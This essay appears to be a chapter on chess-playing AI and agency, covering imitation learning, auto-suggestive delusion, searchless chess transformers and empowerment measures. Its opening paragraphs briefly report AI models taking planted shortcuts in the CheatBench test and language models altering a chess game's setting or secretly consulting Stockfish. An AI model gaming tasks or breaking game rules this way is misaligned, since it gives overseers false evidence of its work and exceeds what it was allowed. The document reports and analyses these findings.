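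Results from games may be weak evidence about other work. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) covers CheatBench, a test in which the Center for AI Safety placed a shortcut in every task. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 5% of certain game tasks and in 100% of tasks such as writing reports. The rates also change quickly between generations of models. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

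These chess experiments break the agent model's boundary between agent and environment in two ways. A model that changes the game's setting alters P(s″ | s, a), the probabilities of the next position, which the usual description holds fixed. When GPT-6 Astra consulted Stockfish, part of its environment did its search. AlphaZero also has a closed move loop, but its moves can do neither of these things, and its designers could model the game without including the program's own workings. A closed move loop is therefore not enough to make a player embedded in its designers' model.

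Even the language models had only some of Emmy's problems. They lacked fixed channels, but nothing in the reported trials gave them a way to change their own parameters. They were still embedded, and for R1 this affected the experiment. The researchers used R1 through an online service, which became unstable under heavy demand as R1 grew popular during the study. They therefore could not give R1 as much time to think as o1-preview, and they believe they underestimated its success rate. Other users' requests had affected how well R1 could play, although those requests were not part of the position on the board.

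## From predicting games to playing them

AlphaZero and MENACE learned from games in which they chose the moves. A *predictive model* of chess instead learns from other players' finished games to assign a probability to each possible next move. *Chessformer* (2026) describes one such model, Maia-3, whose designers trained it on blitz games (a few minutes per player) from the website Lichess. Maia-3 receives a position and both players' ratings and predicts the move the human made. The designers count how often the prediction is correct.

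This test has no move loop, because the recorded game continues with the human's move whatever Maia-3 predicted.

A small program can turn such a predictor into a player. The program sends the model the current position, picks the legal move with the highest probability (or samples one according to the probabilities), plays it, waits for the opponent's reply and sends the model the new position. The network is unchanged, but its predictions now serve as the policy in this loop.

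Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, point out that a model that predicts a grandmaster's moves can play chess in this way, but argue that it will usually play worse than the grandmaster. This is partly because of ordinary prediction errors, whose effects can spread through the rest of the game. Two other problems remain even if the model predicts the recorded games as well as any model could.

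### Errors that lead to unfamiliar positions

Suppose a model chooses the expert's move 99% of the time in positions from the expert's own games. Over 40 recorded positions it makes 0.4 errors on average. In a real game, its first error may produce a position unlike any in the records, where it is more likely to err again. In the worst case it errs on every move from then on. Move t is then an error whenever at least one of the first t moves went wrong, so the expected number of errors in a game of T moves is

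the sum of (1 − 0.99ᵗ) for t = 1 to T.

This comes to 7.2 errors in a 40-move game and 25.3 in an 80-move game, about 3.5 times as many.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this growth can be quadratic in the length of the task. Imitation learning means training a policy to reproduce an expert's choices. If each move has a cost between 0 and 1, J(π) is the expected total cost of the learner's policy π, and J(π*) is the expert's, then

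J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where ε is the probability that the learner departs from the expert in states that the expert visits. For ε = 0.01 and T = 40, the bound allows an extra cost of 16. The bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the extra cost really does grow with the square of T.

The worst case in chess is less extreme if only the result counts. The probability that the learner departs from the expert during the game is at most Tε, or 40% in the example (the exact figure is 33%). If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the expected result can fall by at most Tε, which grows in proportion to the length of the game. The quadratic bound matters for totals that build up move by move, such as the number of moves on which the learner departs from the expert.

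The obvious remedy, more expert games, may not help, because experts rarely get into the positions that a weak player reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) that gets the expert's advice about exactly those positions:

1. The expert plays, and the learner trains on the expert's choices.
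2. The learner plays, and the expert records what they would have done in each state that the learner reached.
3. The designers add these answers to all the earlier data and train the learner again.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the version that does best in a final test.

Ross and colleagues tried this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A learner trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, since most were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the learner trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it never showed how to get unstuck.

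DAgger's guarantee depends on how recoverable mistakes are. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With enough rounds, the learner's extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now its error rate in the states it reaches itself. If an expert can always repair the damage within a few moves, u stays small and the extra cost grows at most linearly with T. If one mistake can spoil everything after it, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. Self-play also trains a network on positions its own moves lead to, but with search in place of the expert.

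In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that much of the apparent inherent disadvantage in these results of learning from recorded games alone, rather than with an expert on call, came from how earlier researchers had measured error. They studied training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model according to the probability it gave to the expert's choice, and analysed the model's errors over whole games instead of single moves. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same state, and the model uses the same parameters for every move, the number of expert games needed grows only linearly with T, even when every move has its own reward. If the total reward has a fixed range, as it does when only a win or loss counts, that number need not grow with T.

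These better results assume that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly. Penalties that add up move by move can still grow quadratically with the length of the game if the expert's choices are partly random, as they are when the "expert" is a crowd of human players. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitation did not get worse as tasks got longer.

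Chess programs that learn from written game records sometimes show the problem plainly by making illegal moves. They have to infer the rules from patterns in the records. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) attributes illegal moves partly to a difference between the games in the training data and those that arise when the model generates moves. Its designers added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards legal moves. They did not reward strong moves, because they wanted to preserve the individual styles of the grandmasters whose games the model had learned from.

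### Conditioning on a move and intervening on it

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a problem that better prediction does not solve, which arises when the expert in the records knew something that the records leave out. In their smallest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. The record shows only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

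Let θ be the number of the box that holds the prize, and a the number of the box that the expert opens. In the records, half the games have a = 1 and half have a = 2, and every game ends with the prize. A perfect predictive model of these records therefore gives each box a probability of 1/2 and then, once the expert has opened one, predicts the prize with certainty. By Bayes' rule, if the expert opens box 1,

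P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

This inference is correct for the expert, who would not have opened box 1 unless the prize was there. If the model plays instead, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and the software adds that choice to the record. The model then makes the same calculation as before and predicts with probability 1 that the prize is there, although a random choice finds it only half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this an *auto-suggestive delusion*, in which the model treats its own move as evidence about something it never observed.

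The calculation goes wrong because it *conditions* on the action, treating a = 1 as a fact that came about in the usual way. The model's own choice is an *intervention*, which sets the variable from outside. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a farmer's lawn sprinkler. If the farmer notices that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, this is evidence about the season and therefore about how much rain has fallen. If the farmer turns it on for ten minutes, it is no evidence about the season at all. The usual notation for an intervention is do(a). In the box game, the intervention leaves the probability of each arrangement where it was:

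P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2.

The chance of finding the prize is therefore

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = P(prize | θ = 1, a = 1) × 1/2 + P(prize | θ = 2, a = 1) × 1/2 = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The records alone do not show that this calculation is right. We also need to know that somebody placed the prize before the expert chose. If a stagehand instead waited for the choice and then put the prize in the chosen box, the records would look identical, but opening box 1 would guarantee a prize in box 1. Conditioning and intervening would then give the same answer. They also give the same answer if the model can see θ, because its own action then provides no further information about θ.

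In the box game, the delusion affects only a prediction about a choice the player has already made. It does more harm when the player still has choices to make. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-lever gambling machine. One lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best lever pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that is not told which lever is best imitates this expert for twenty rounds. It starts by giving each lever a 20% chance of being the best.

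Suppose it pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. If it conditions on its own pull, the probability that lever 3 is the best becomes

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.15 / 0.45 = 33%.

The failure has made lever 3 look better, because the model counts its own pull as an expert's recommendation. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out:

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.25 / 3.25 = 8%.

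Ortega and colleagues printed three games for each method. With conditioning, the model settled on the wrong lever in two of the three games. In one of these, it pulled the same poor lever 19 times out of 20 and collected five payouts. With interventions, it tried more levers early and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each game.

This problem can also arise in chess, even though both players can see the whole board. A predictor with unlimited computing power could, in principle, work out from the position whether a bishop sacrifice is sound, but a real model cannot calculate that far. In a grandmaster's game, the sacrifice is good evidence that the grandmaster found a winning continuation. If the model chooses the same sacrifice because it looks typical of grandmasters, nobody has found one, but the model's later predictions may still treat the attack as sound. Something similar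 can happen with text. Douglas and colleagues describe a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts the next words from text that includes the name, and it may go on to write about Maxwell as the established author.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to have an expert who knows θ take part in training. The model assigns probabilities to the expert's possible next actions and draws its own action from them, and the game continues from the model's action. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the training penalises the model if it gave that action a low probability. Ortega and colleagues call this *counterfactual teaching* because the penalty concerns an action the expert did not carry out. A model trained this way learns to give the probabilities that follow from treating its past actions as interventions.

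The procedure resembles DAgger but solves a different problem. DAgger helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, and not at all once its predictions are exact. When θ is hidden, predicting the records exactly still produces the delusion. Recorded games cannot replace the live expert. If the model opens box 1 where the record has box 2, the record doesn't show what would have happened next, and another record that begins with box 1 may come from a game with the prize somewhere else.

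Researchers have since used the same idea for a model whose outputs people read and act on. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats publishing a forecast as an intervention, so the predictor can forecast the effects of its own forecast. The design keeps those effects out of the training signal, so that training does not favour a forecast because of what it causes.

### The three cards game

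To get a strong player from records of mixed quality, people can ask a model for the moves that winners made. They mark the start of every recorded game with its result, train the model on the marked records, and set the marker to "win" when the model plays. The model then returns P(move | position, win) instead of P(move | position). Ortega and colleagues warn that this can also cause a delusion, because the designer chose the marker and it is not evidence of anything. Douglas and colleagues found another problem, which arises even when nothing about the game is hidden.

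In the three cards game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability 1/2 whatever the other two cards are. If the first card is a diamond and either of the others is a heart, the player loses.

Now suppose the records come from players who chose every card at random. Half of them opened with a heart, and half of those won, which makes 1/4 of all players. Another half opened with a diamond, but only a quarter of those went on to play two more diamonds, which makes 1/8. So 3/8 of all players won, and the share of winners who opened with a diamond is

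P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (3/8) = 1/3.

A model that predicts winners perfectly therefore opens with a heart two times out of three, even though it would play perfectly after a diamond. Every winner who opened with a diamond played two more, so the model would always do the same. It gives the opening diamond a low probability because the random players who opened with one usually failed to play two more. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*, meaning that the model chooses moves as if a less competent player were going to finish the game.

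Something like this could happen with a sharp chess opening that wins if played accurately and loses otherwise. If most of the players in the records misplayed it, the winners would mostly have chosen quieter openings. A model conditioned on winning would then avoid the sharp opening even if it could play it well.

The model's own games contain the information that the random players' games lack. Suppose the designers let the model play, keep the games it wins, train it on those, and repeat. After the first round of conditioning, a diamond opening always wins and a heart opening wins half the time. If the chance of opening with a diamond is x, the next round changes it to

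x / (x + (1 − x)/2) = 2x / (1 + x).

| Policy | Chance of opening with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| After one round | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After two rounds | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After three rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After four rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The first round makes the opening worse, but it improves the play after a diamond so much that the chance of winning still rises from 3/8 to 2/3. Each later round doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, so the chance of that opening returns to the random players' 1/2 after the second round.

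Search can find the answer without retraining. A program that works backwards from the end of the game values the opening diamond by its best continuation, which is a certain win. Douglas and colleagues suggest that tree search succeeds in game programs partly because it fixes this kind of incoherence.

### When retraining leads to the best policy

Douglas and colleagues prove that the process works in general under certain assumptions. Write G(π) for the policy that results from conditioning a policy π on winning, so that G(π) gives action a in state s the probability P(a | s, win) under π. Starting from π₀, the process produces π₁ = G(π₀), π₂ = G(π₁) and so on. The theorem states that these policies converge to an optimal policy π* if:

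- the game has a fixed starting state, a fixed number of moves, and finitely many states and actions;
- the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, and stay the same throughout;
- the player either wins or doesn't, with a probability that depends only on the last state and action; and
- π₀ gives every action in every state a probability above zero.

Convergence here means that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π* and πₖ goes to zero as k grows. This divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are the same.

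The proof begins with a single-move game. Each round multiplies the probability of each action by its chance of winning and then rescales, so after k rounds the probability of action a is proportional to π₀(a) × P(win | a)ᵏ. If one action wins 90% of the time and another 60%, each round multiplies the odds between them by 1.5, and ten rounds multiply them by about 58. In a longer game, the last move improves this way regardless of what happens earlier. Once the last move is nearly optimal, the same argument applies to the move before it, and so on back to the first.

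The last condition is the easiest to break in practice. An action with zero probability never appears in a winning game, so retraining cannot bring it back, just as MENACE never again plays a move whose last bead is gone. The theorem also assumes exact probabilities, which a designer can only estimate from a limited number of games. In a version of the cards game with 20 rounds, a random player would play 20 diamonds about once in a million games, so a sample of 10,000 games would have only about a 1% chance of containing a win with a diamond opening. Because the opponent is part of the environment, the condition about fixed probabilities also restricts the theorem to opponents whose policies do not change, which excludes those who learn.

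### The padlock and tic-tac-toe experiments

To see whether retraining also helps real networks, Douglas and colleagues trained small *transformers*, the type of network used in language models. They tested for auto-suggestive delusion with a padlock made of 15 two-way switches. The switches start in random positions, the player flips one per turn, and the lock opens when all 15 match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The experts in the training records know the whole code and open the lock in at most 15 moves. The model can learn the ten fixed digits from these records, but not the five random ones.

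In the records, the lock opens as soon as the expert finishes with the last switches, so the model learns to predict success at that point. It then predicts success after its own flips too, even though they are partly guesses. Douglas and colleagues measured this delusion as the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the lock opening and the correct ones. They then had the model play, marked the games in which it didn't find the code as failures, and trained it on the results.

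| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert records only | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert records, then the model's own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | Not measured | 0.05% |

The delusion measure fell by a factor of nearly eight, but the success rate barely changed. The model became much better at predicting what its moves would do without becoming much better at choosing them. The success rate may have been so low because the models tried too few combinations. A player that sets the ten known switches correctly and then flips the five unknown ones in turn tries 6 of the 32 possible combinations, which gives it a 19% chance of opening the lock. Both models did slightly worse than that. A better player would keep trying combinations. The expert records still helped a great deal, since a model that had seen only random games (bottom row) opened about one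 lock in 2,000.

Douglas and colleagues studied predictor-policy incoherence using tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moves at random. They trained a model on all 255,168 possible games. They then conditioned it on victory, recorded 10,000 of its games, trained it on those and repeated the process once. The results are averages over four runs of the whole experiment, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The incoherence columns give the KL divergence between the model's moves with and without conditioning on victory.

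| Model conditioned on victory | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose with each round, mostly in the first. They were still far from perfect, since a good player moving first never loses and beats a random opponent in almost every game. Incoherence fell after the first round but rose after the second, ending higher than it began for the model moving first.

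This doesn't contradict the theorem, under which incoherence only has to disappear in the limit. Even in the three cards game, incoherence doesn't fall steadily for the opening move. By the same measure, it rises from 0.057 to 0.059 after the first round, then drops to 0.057 and then 0.044. But the result does make the experiment better evidence for stronger play than for the proposed explanation. Two rounds of extra practice against the same random opponent could have raised the scores for other reasons, such as teaching the model which moves that opponent tends to punish least.

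### DeepMind's chess transformer without search

These experiments used games small enough to analyze completely. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) showed how well a program could play chess using prediction alone. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used the Stockfish engine to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. To play, the software runs the model on each legal move in the current position and makes the move with the highest predicted value, without examining the positions that might follow.

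The largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero using 400 search simulations. Memorization cannot explain the puzzle score, because only about 1% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. In a tournament among programs, the model was rated 2,299, compared with 1,777 for AlphaZero's policy network on its own and 2,470 for AlphaZero with search.

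In tests with a smaller network, Ruoss and colleagues found that predicting the value of every move worked better than predicting only Stockfish's top move. The network that predicted values chose Stockfish's top move in 63.0% of test positions, compared with 56.7% for the other network, and solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 65.7%. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move in the sequence is right, so small differences per move can add up. Most of the advantage seems to come from the amount of data, since each position provides many move values but only one top move. When all the networks trained on the same amount of data, most of the difference disappeared.

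The model's weaknesses in real games came largely from its input. It received the current position and a few details, such as castling rights and the fifty-move-rule count. Unlike AlphaZero, it received no earlier positions. Ruoss and colleagues describe two kinds of error that this caused.

A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times. The model could not tell whether a position was new or had already occurred twice, so it could draw a won game by repeating moves. The designers added a check that sets a move's value to 50% if it would immediately cause a draw by repetition. This stops the model from making that move by mistake, but doesn't help it avoid being forced into a repetition later.

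The model was also slow to finish games it was winning easily. The training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, however many moves it took. In one game, the model could have forced mate in three moves but chose a check that led to mate in five. The slower mate would have been harmless if the model had carried it out, but it had no record of its previous choice, so it could switch to a different winning plan on each move. Each extra move was another chance to make a mistake, and the model sometimes drew or even lost such games. When its five best moves all had values above 99%, the designers had Stockfish, which uses search, confirm this and choose among them, so the player was not searchless in those positions.

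Both errors come from the move loop. In a test on separate positions, it doesn't matter that the model can't detect repeated positions, and a mate in five is as good an answer as a mate in three. The model can return to a position or abandon its own plan only in a game.

The rating of 2,895 also calls for caution, because the same model was rated only 2,299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons: humans resign lost games, while programs play on; humans and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable; and programs may punish the model's occasional tactical errors more severely. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a similar network, which the team behind the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero designed to play well rather than to copy Stockfish. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's networks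 of comparable size played better than theirs with less computation.

### Chess models in 2025 and 2026

More recent work looks more closely at the difference between answering chess questions and playing whole games. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) distinguishes training a chess transformer on positions that Stockfish has evaluated from training it only on the moves of past games. The study's model takes a position as input, so it can suggest a move for any arrangement of the pieces, including one that no normal game would reach.

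Language models have become much better at chess. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) found that no language model played at competition level by reasoning in words, and that OpenAI's o3 was the best of the reasoning models. By October, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) had introduced Queen, a language model that recommends moves and explains them. Its designers rated it in full games against eight engines of different strengths, which they considered more robust than counting best moves on a fixed set of positions. Queen scored more than 450 rating points above the Gemini model they tested and more than 600 above another leading general model. Each rating is based on only 32 games, but gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. Queen was still weaker than the Leela engine, which Queen's designers attribute to the difficulty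 of putting an engine's knowledge into words.

Puzzle tests also show a large gap between language models and engines. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) tested both on 300 forced-checkmate puzzles. Stockfish found the correct move in every position, even when limited to 0.05 seconds, and all the openly available language models with chess training scored far lower. One model trained only on pairs of positions and best moves scored 2.2%. These low scores do not reflect a limit of transformers in general, since Ruoss and colleagues' transformer solved most of the puzzles in its own tests without search.

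The rules of a test determine which weaknesses it can reveal. In *Game Arena* (2026), language models play 40 games against each opponent. On every turn, a model receives the current position and all previous moves, which removes the cause of the repetition errors in DeepMind's transformer. But it doesn't receive a list of legal moves, and if it keeps proposing illegal ones, it loses the whole game rather than just one answer.

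Giving a model the history of the game also improves its predictions of human players. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that takes as input the last 20 moves as well as the position, the players' skill and the time on the clock. The history raised its accuracy by 5.24 percentage points over a version given only the position. Earlier moves are evidence about the person who made them. Someone who has just played three careless moves may be tired or short of time, and may well play another.

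If such a model plays a game itself, though, some of the moves in its history are its own. Suppose it picks a weak move by chance. In a human game, that move would suggest a player in trouble, so the model would predict more weak moves. It would then be likely to choose one, making the next weak move even more probable. This is the mistake with the prize and the frog, repeated over a whole game. The gain of 5.24 points comes from predicting human games, where this mistake cannot occur, so it does not show how much the mistake would weaken the model as a player.

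## Whether influence in both directions is enough for agency

When software feeds a predictor's moves back to it as new positions, the predictor acquires a move loop. On one view of agency, that is enough to make it an agent. The view consists of three claims:

1. An agent's observations influence its actions.
2. Its actions influence its later observations.
3. Any system that meets both of these conditions is an agent.

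A chess program solving unrelated puzzles does not influence what it observes later, and a player that never looks at the board is not influenced by it, so neither would be an agent. Most of the objections are to claim 3, but measuring claim 2 also causes problems, because a program can change the board with every move and still score zero.

### Feedback towards a target

Alex Flint's *Feedback is central to agency* describes an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of its own behaviour. A car on a precisely known route with no obstacles can follow a stored list of turns, as the open-loop tic-tac-toe player followed its list of squares. In traffic, the car has to respond to its sensors. A thermostat responds to its sensor in a very simple way, by turning on the heater when the room is colder than the set temperature. Self-driving cars also simulate many possible plans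 before acting, so they have one feedback loop inside another, like AlphaZero's search loop inside its move loop.

Flint's last example is a tree, which runs no search as far as anyone knows. It still grows less where something blocks the light, regrows lost limbs and shifts its roots when its water source moves. The example counts against reserving the word "agent" for programs that search. That narrower test would count the complete AlphaGo Zero as an agent but not its raw network, which also responds to the board.

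Flint requires more than influence in both directions. The device must also move the whole system, including itself and its surroundings, towards a target configuration in a wide variety of environments. A thermostat's target is a room at the set temperature, and a chess engine's is presumably a board on which the opponent is in checkmate.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, had already made a similar addition. They define an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program is not an agent under this definition, because its output would not normally affect its later input. Neither is an ordinary spell checker, although one that corrects text as somebody types might be. A program that solves puzzles differs from one that plays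 a game in much the same way.

### Measuring influence in bits

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, leave out the target and the agenda. They speculate that anything with inputs and outputs is an agent exactly when it has "non-zero plasticity and non-zero empowerment". Plasticity is the influence of observations on actions, and empowerment is the influence of actions on observations. The paper defines both using information theory.

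The *entropy* of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits. The *mutual information* between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot show whether the moves influenced the boards or the boards influenced the moves. In 1990 the information theorist James Massey introduced *directed information*, which takes the order of events into account:

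I(X → Y) = the sum of I(X₁…Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to n.

Each term measures how much the X values so far reveal about the next Y, beyond what the earlier Y values already revealed. In a board game, the player sees board Oᵢ before it makes move Aᵢ, so for one player in one environment the two quantities are

plasticity = the sum of I(O₁…Oᵢ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to n,

empowerment = the sum of I(A₁…Aᵢ₋₁; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁) for i = 2 to n.

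Abel and colleagues let the player act first, which shifts the indices by one but makes no important difference. They also extend the definitions to measure the influence of any stretch of actions on any stretch of observations, instead of using the whole game. An observer can also take the largest value over a set of players for empowerment, or over a set of environments for plasticity. The older definitions of empowerment, which go back to 2005, all take this maximum.

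### Three players and one counter

A game with one counter is small enough to compute plasticity and empowerment by hand. The board has a left and a right square, and a fair coin decides where the counter starts. The player sees the board (O₁) and names a square (A₁), the counter goes there, and the player sees the new board (O₂). For this single turn, plasticity is I(O₁; A₁) and empowerment is I(A₁; O₂ | O₁).

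The puzzle solver sees the same kind of board, but an editor flips a coin to set the next one, whatever the solver answers. The solver always names the square where the counter is. Its answer has an entropy of 1 bit before the puzzle appears and 0 bits afterwards, so its plasticity is 1 bit. Its empowerment is zero because the next puzzle does not depend on its answer.

The coin flipper plays the real game but picks either square with equal probability without looking at the board, so its plasticity is zero. Its move determines which of two equally likely boards comes next, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

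The third player responds to the board, but not reliably. It names the empty square three times in four and the counter's square otherwise. Over many games it names left and right equally often, so its move has an entropy of 1 bit for somebody who hasn't seen the board. The entropy is 0.81 bits for somebody who has. The player's plasticity is the difference, 0.19 bits. The move then resolves the remaining 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the next board.

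| Player | Plasticity | Empowerment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle solver | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Coin flipper | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Player that answers the board | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

Only the player that answers the board has both quantities above zero, so the proposed definition gives a sensible verdict on all three.

The totals follow a *conservation law*, by which plasticity and empowerment always add up to the total mutual information between the observations and the actions. Here that is 1 bit, the information that the two boards together give about the move. Massey and Massey proved the law for directed information in 2005, and Abel and colleagues extended it.

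The law leads to what Abel and colleagues call a tension between the two quantities. Their sum cannot exceed the number of observations times log₂ of the number of possible observations, or the number of actions times log₂ of the number of possible actions, whichever is smaller. One move with two options allows at most 1 bit, and all three players reach this limit. (The published formula counts one observation and one action too few, because it subtracts the endpoints of windows that include both ends. For a single move, it would give a limit of zero, which these players exceed.)

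The paper gives the example of a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light follows a random process, so this is where the mouse can learn most from the light. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so this is where the mouse has the most influence. In the rooms between, the more the mouse can influence the light, the less it can learn from it. The limit applies only within the same stretch of actions and observations, so a player can alternate between being influenced and exerting influence.

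### A chess engine that always makes the same move

If the third player always named the empty square, its plasticity would rise to 1 bit and its empowerment would fall to zero. The puzzle solver has the same scores, although the third player's move would still decide where the counter goes.

The same thing happens to any deterministic chess engine, which always makes the same move after the same history. Anyone who knows the boards so far can work out the engine's moves, so learning the moves adds no information about the next board, and every term in the sum for empowerment is zero. This holds for every opponent and every stretch of the game, whether the player or the environment goes first.

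Suppose an engine always opens with its king's pawn against the earlier opponent who replies with the king's pawn 60% of the time and the queen's bishop's pawn 40% of the time. The reply has an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the engine answers the two replies differently, its plasticity at the second move is also 0.97 bits, but its empowerment is still zero.

This engine's score follows from results by Abel and colleagues, although they don't discuss the engine itself. They point out that a player and an environment are the same kind of mathematical object, a rule that maps a history to the next symbol or to probabilities over symbols. Swapping their roles therefore gives the *mirror result*, that the player's plasticity is the environment's empowerment and vice versa. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's influence on Bob's actions is both her empowerment and his plasticity. Abel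 and colleagues also note that every player has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. By the mirror result, a deterministic player has zero empowerment in every environment.

Two deterministic engines that start from the usual position play the same game every time, so both quantities are zero for both engines. For one player and one opponent, they can both be above zero only if both sides behave partly at random. This makes the definition look wrong, because a program can lose its status as an agent by playing more consistently. In the earlier search example, AlphaGo Zero had visited three moves 10, 5 and 2 times. If each move leaves a recognisably different board, the empowerment of the program's policy at that turn depends on the temperature τ:

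| How the program chooses | Empowerment at that turn |
|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 1.33 bits |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.90 bits |
| Always the most-visited move | 0 |

By this measure, AlphaGo Zero would have been an agent in its training games, where it varied its openings, but hardly one in its matches, where τ, the setting that controls how randomly it chose moves, was near zero.

The engine's moves still affect the board even though the directed information is zero. If somebody made a different move for the engine, the next board would be different. Directed information computed from the engine's own games does not capture this effect, because those games contain no such interventions. This quantity measures what an observer could learn from the moves, which is nothing if the observer could already predict them.

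### Measuring over a set of policies

Taking the maximum over a set of policies avoids the score of zero, because some of those policies include moves that this engine never makes. White has 20 legal first moves, and the board still shows which one White chose after any reply by Black. White's empowerment over the next board is therefore log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, against any opponent. The puzzle solver still scores zero, since no policy could make its answers affect the next puzzle.

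| Player | Plasticity | Empowerment of its own policy | Empowerment over all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle solver | Above 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flipper | 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Deterministic engine, varied opponent | Above 0 | 0 | Above 0 |

The engine gets the expected verdict in the right-hand column, but the engine itself no longer affects its score. AlphaZero and a beginner have the same empowerment in the same position. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) states that the policy that reaches the maximum is only a way to score a state and does not describe what anyone will do. Claim 2 therefore means only that some player in this seat could influence what comes next. Only plasticity can distinguish one player from another in a given game.

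Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish *potential* empowerment, which covers all available choices, from *actual* empowerment, which takes the player's preferences into account. A footballer with the ball has many options, but in front of an open goal the preference for scoring leaves only one. In their simulated maze, one arm ends in cheese and the other in a shock, and a cue shows which is which. Potential empowerment starts at 1 bit, because the two arms offer the same uncertain prospect and count as one option. It rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, after a visit to the cue, and falls to zero in either arm, because the player is stuck there. A cheese-loving player always visits the cue and then takes the cheese, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout, like the engine's. Wilson and colleagues chose the potential measure because they considered the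 actual one too narrow for their purpose.

The result then depends on which policies the set includes. A frozen network with a fixed search procedure can carry out only one policy, so if the set includes only what the engine can do as built, its empowerment is again zero. If the set includes every policy the rules allow, any player with a choice of moves that visibly affect the next board passes the test.

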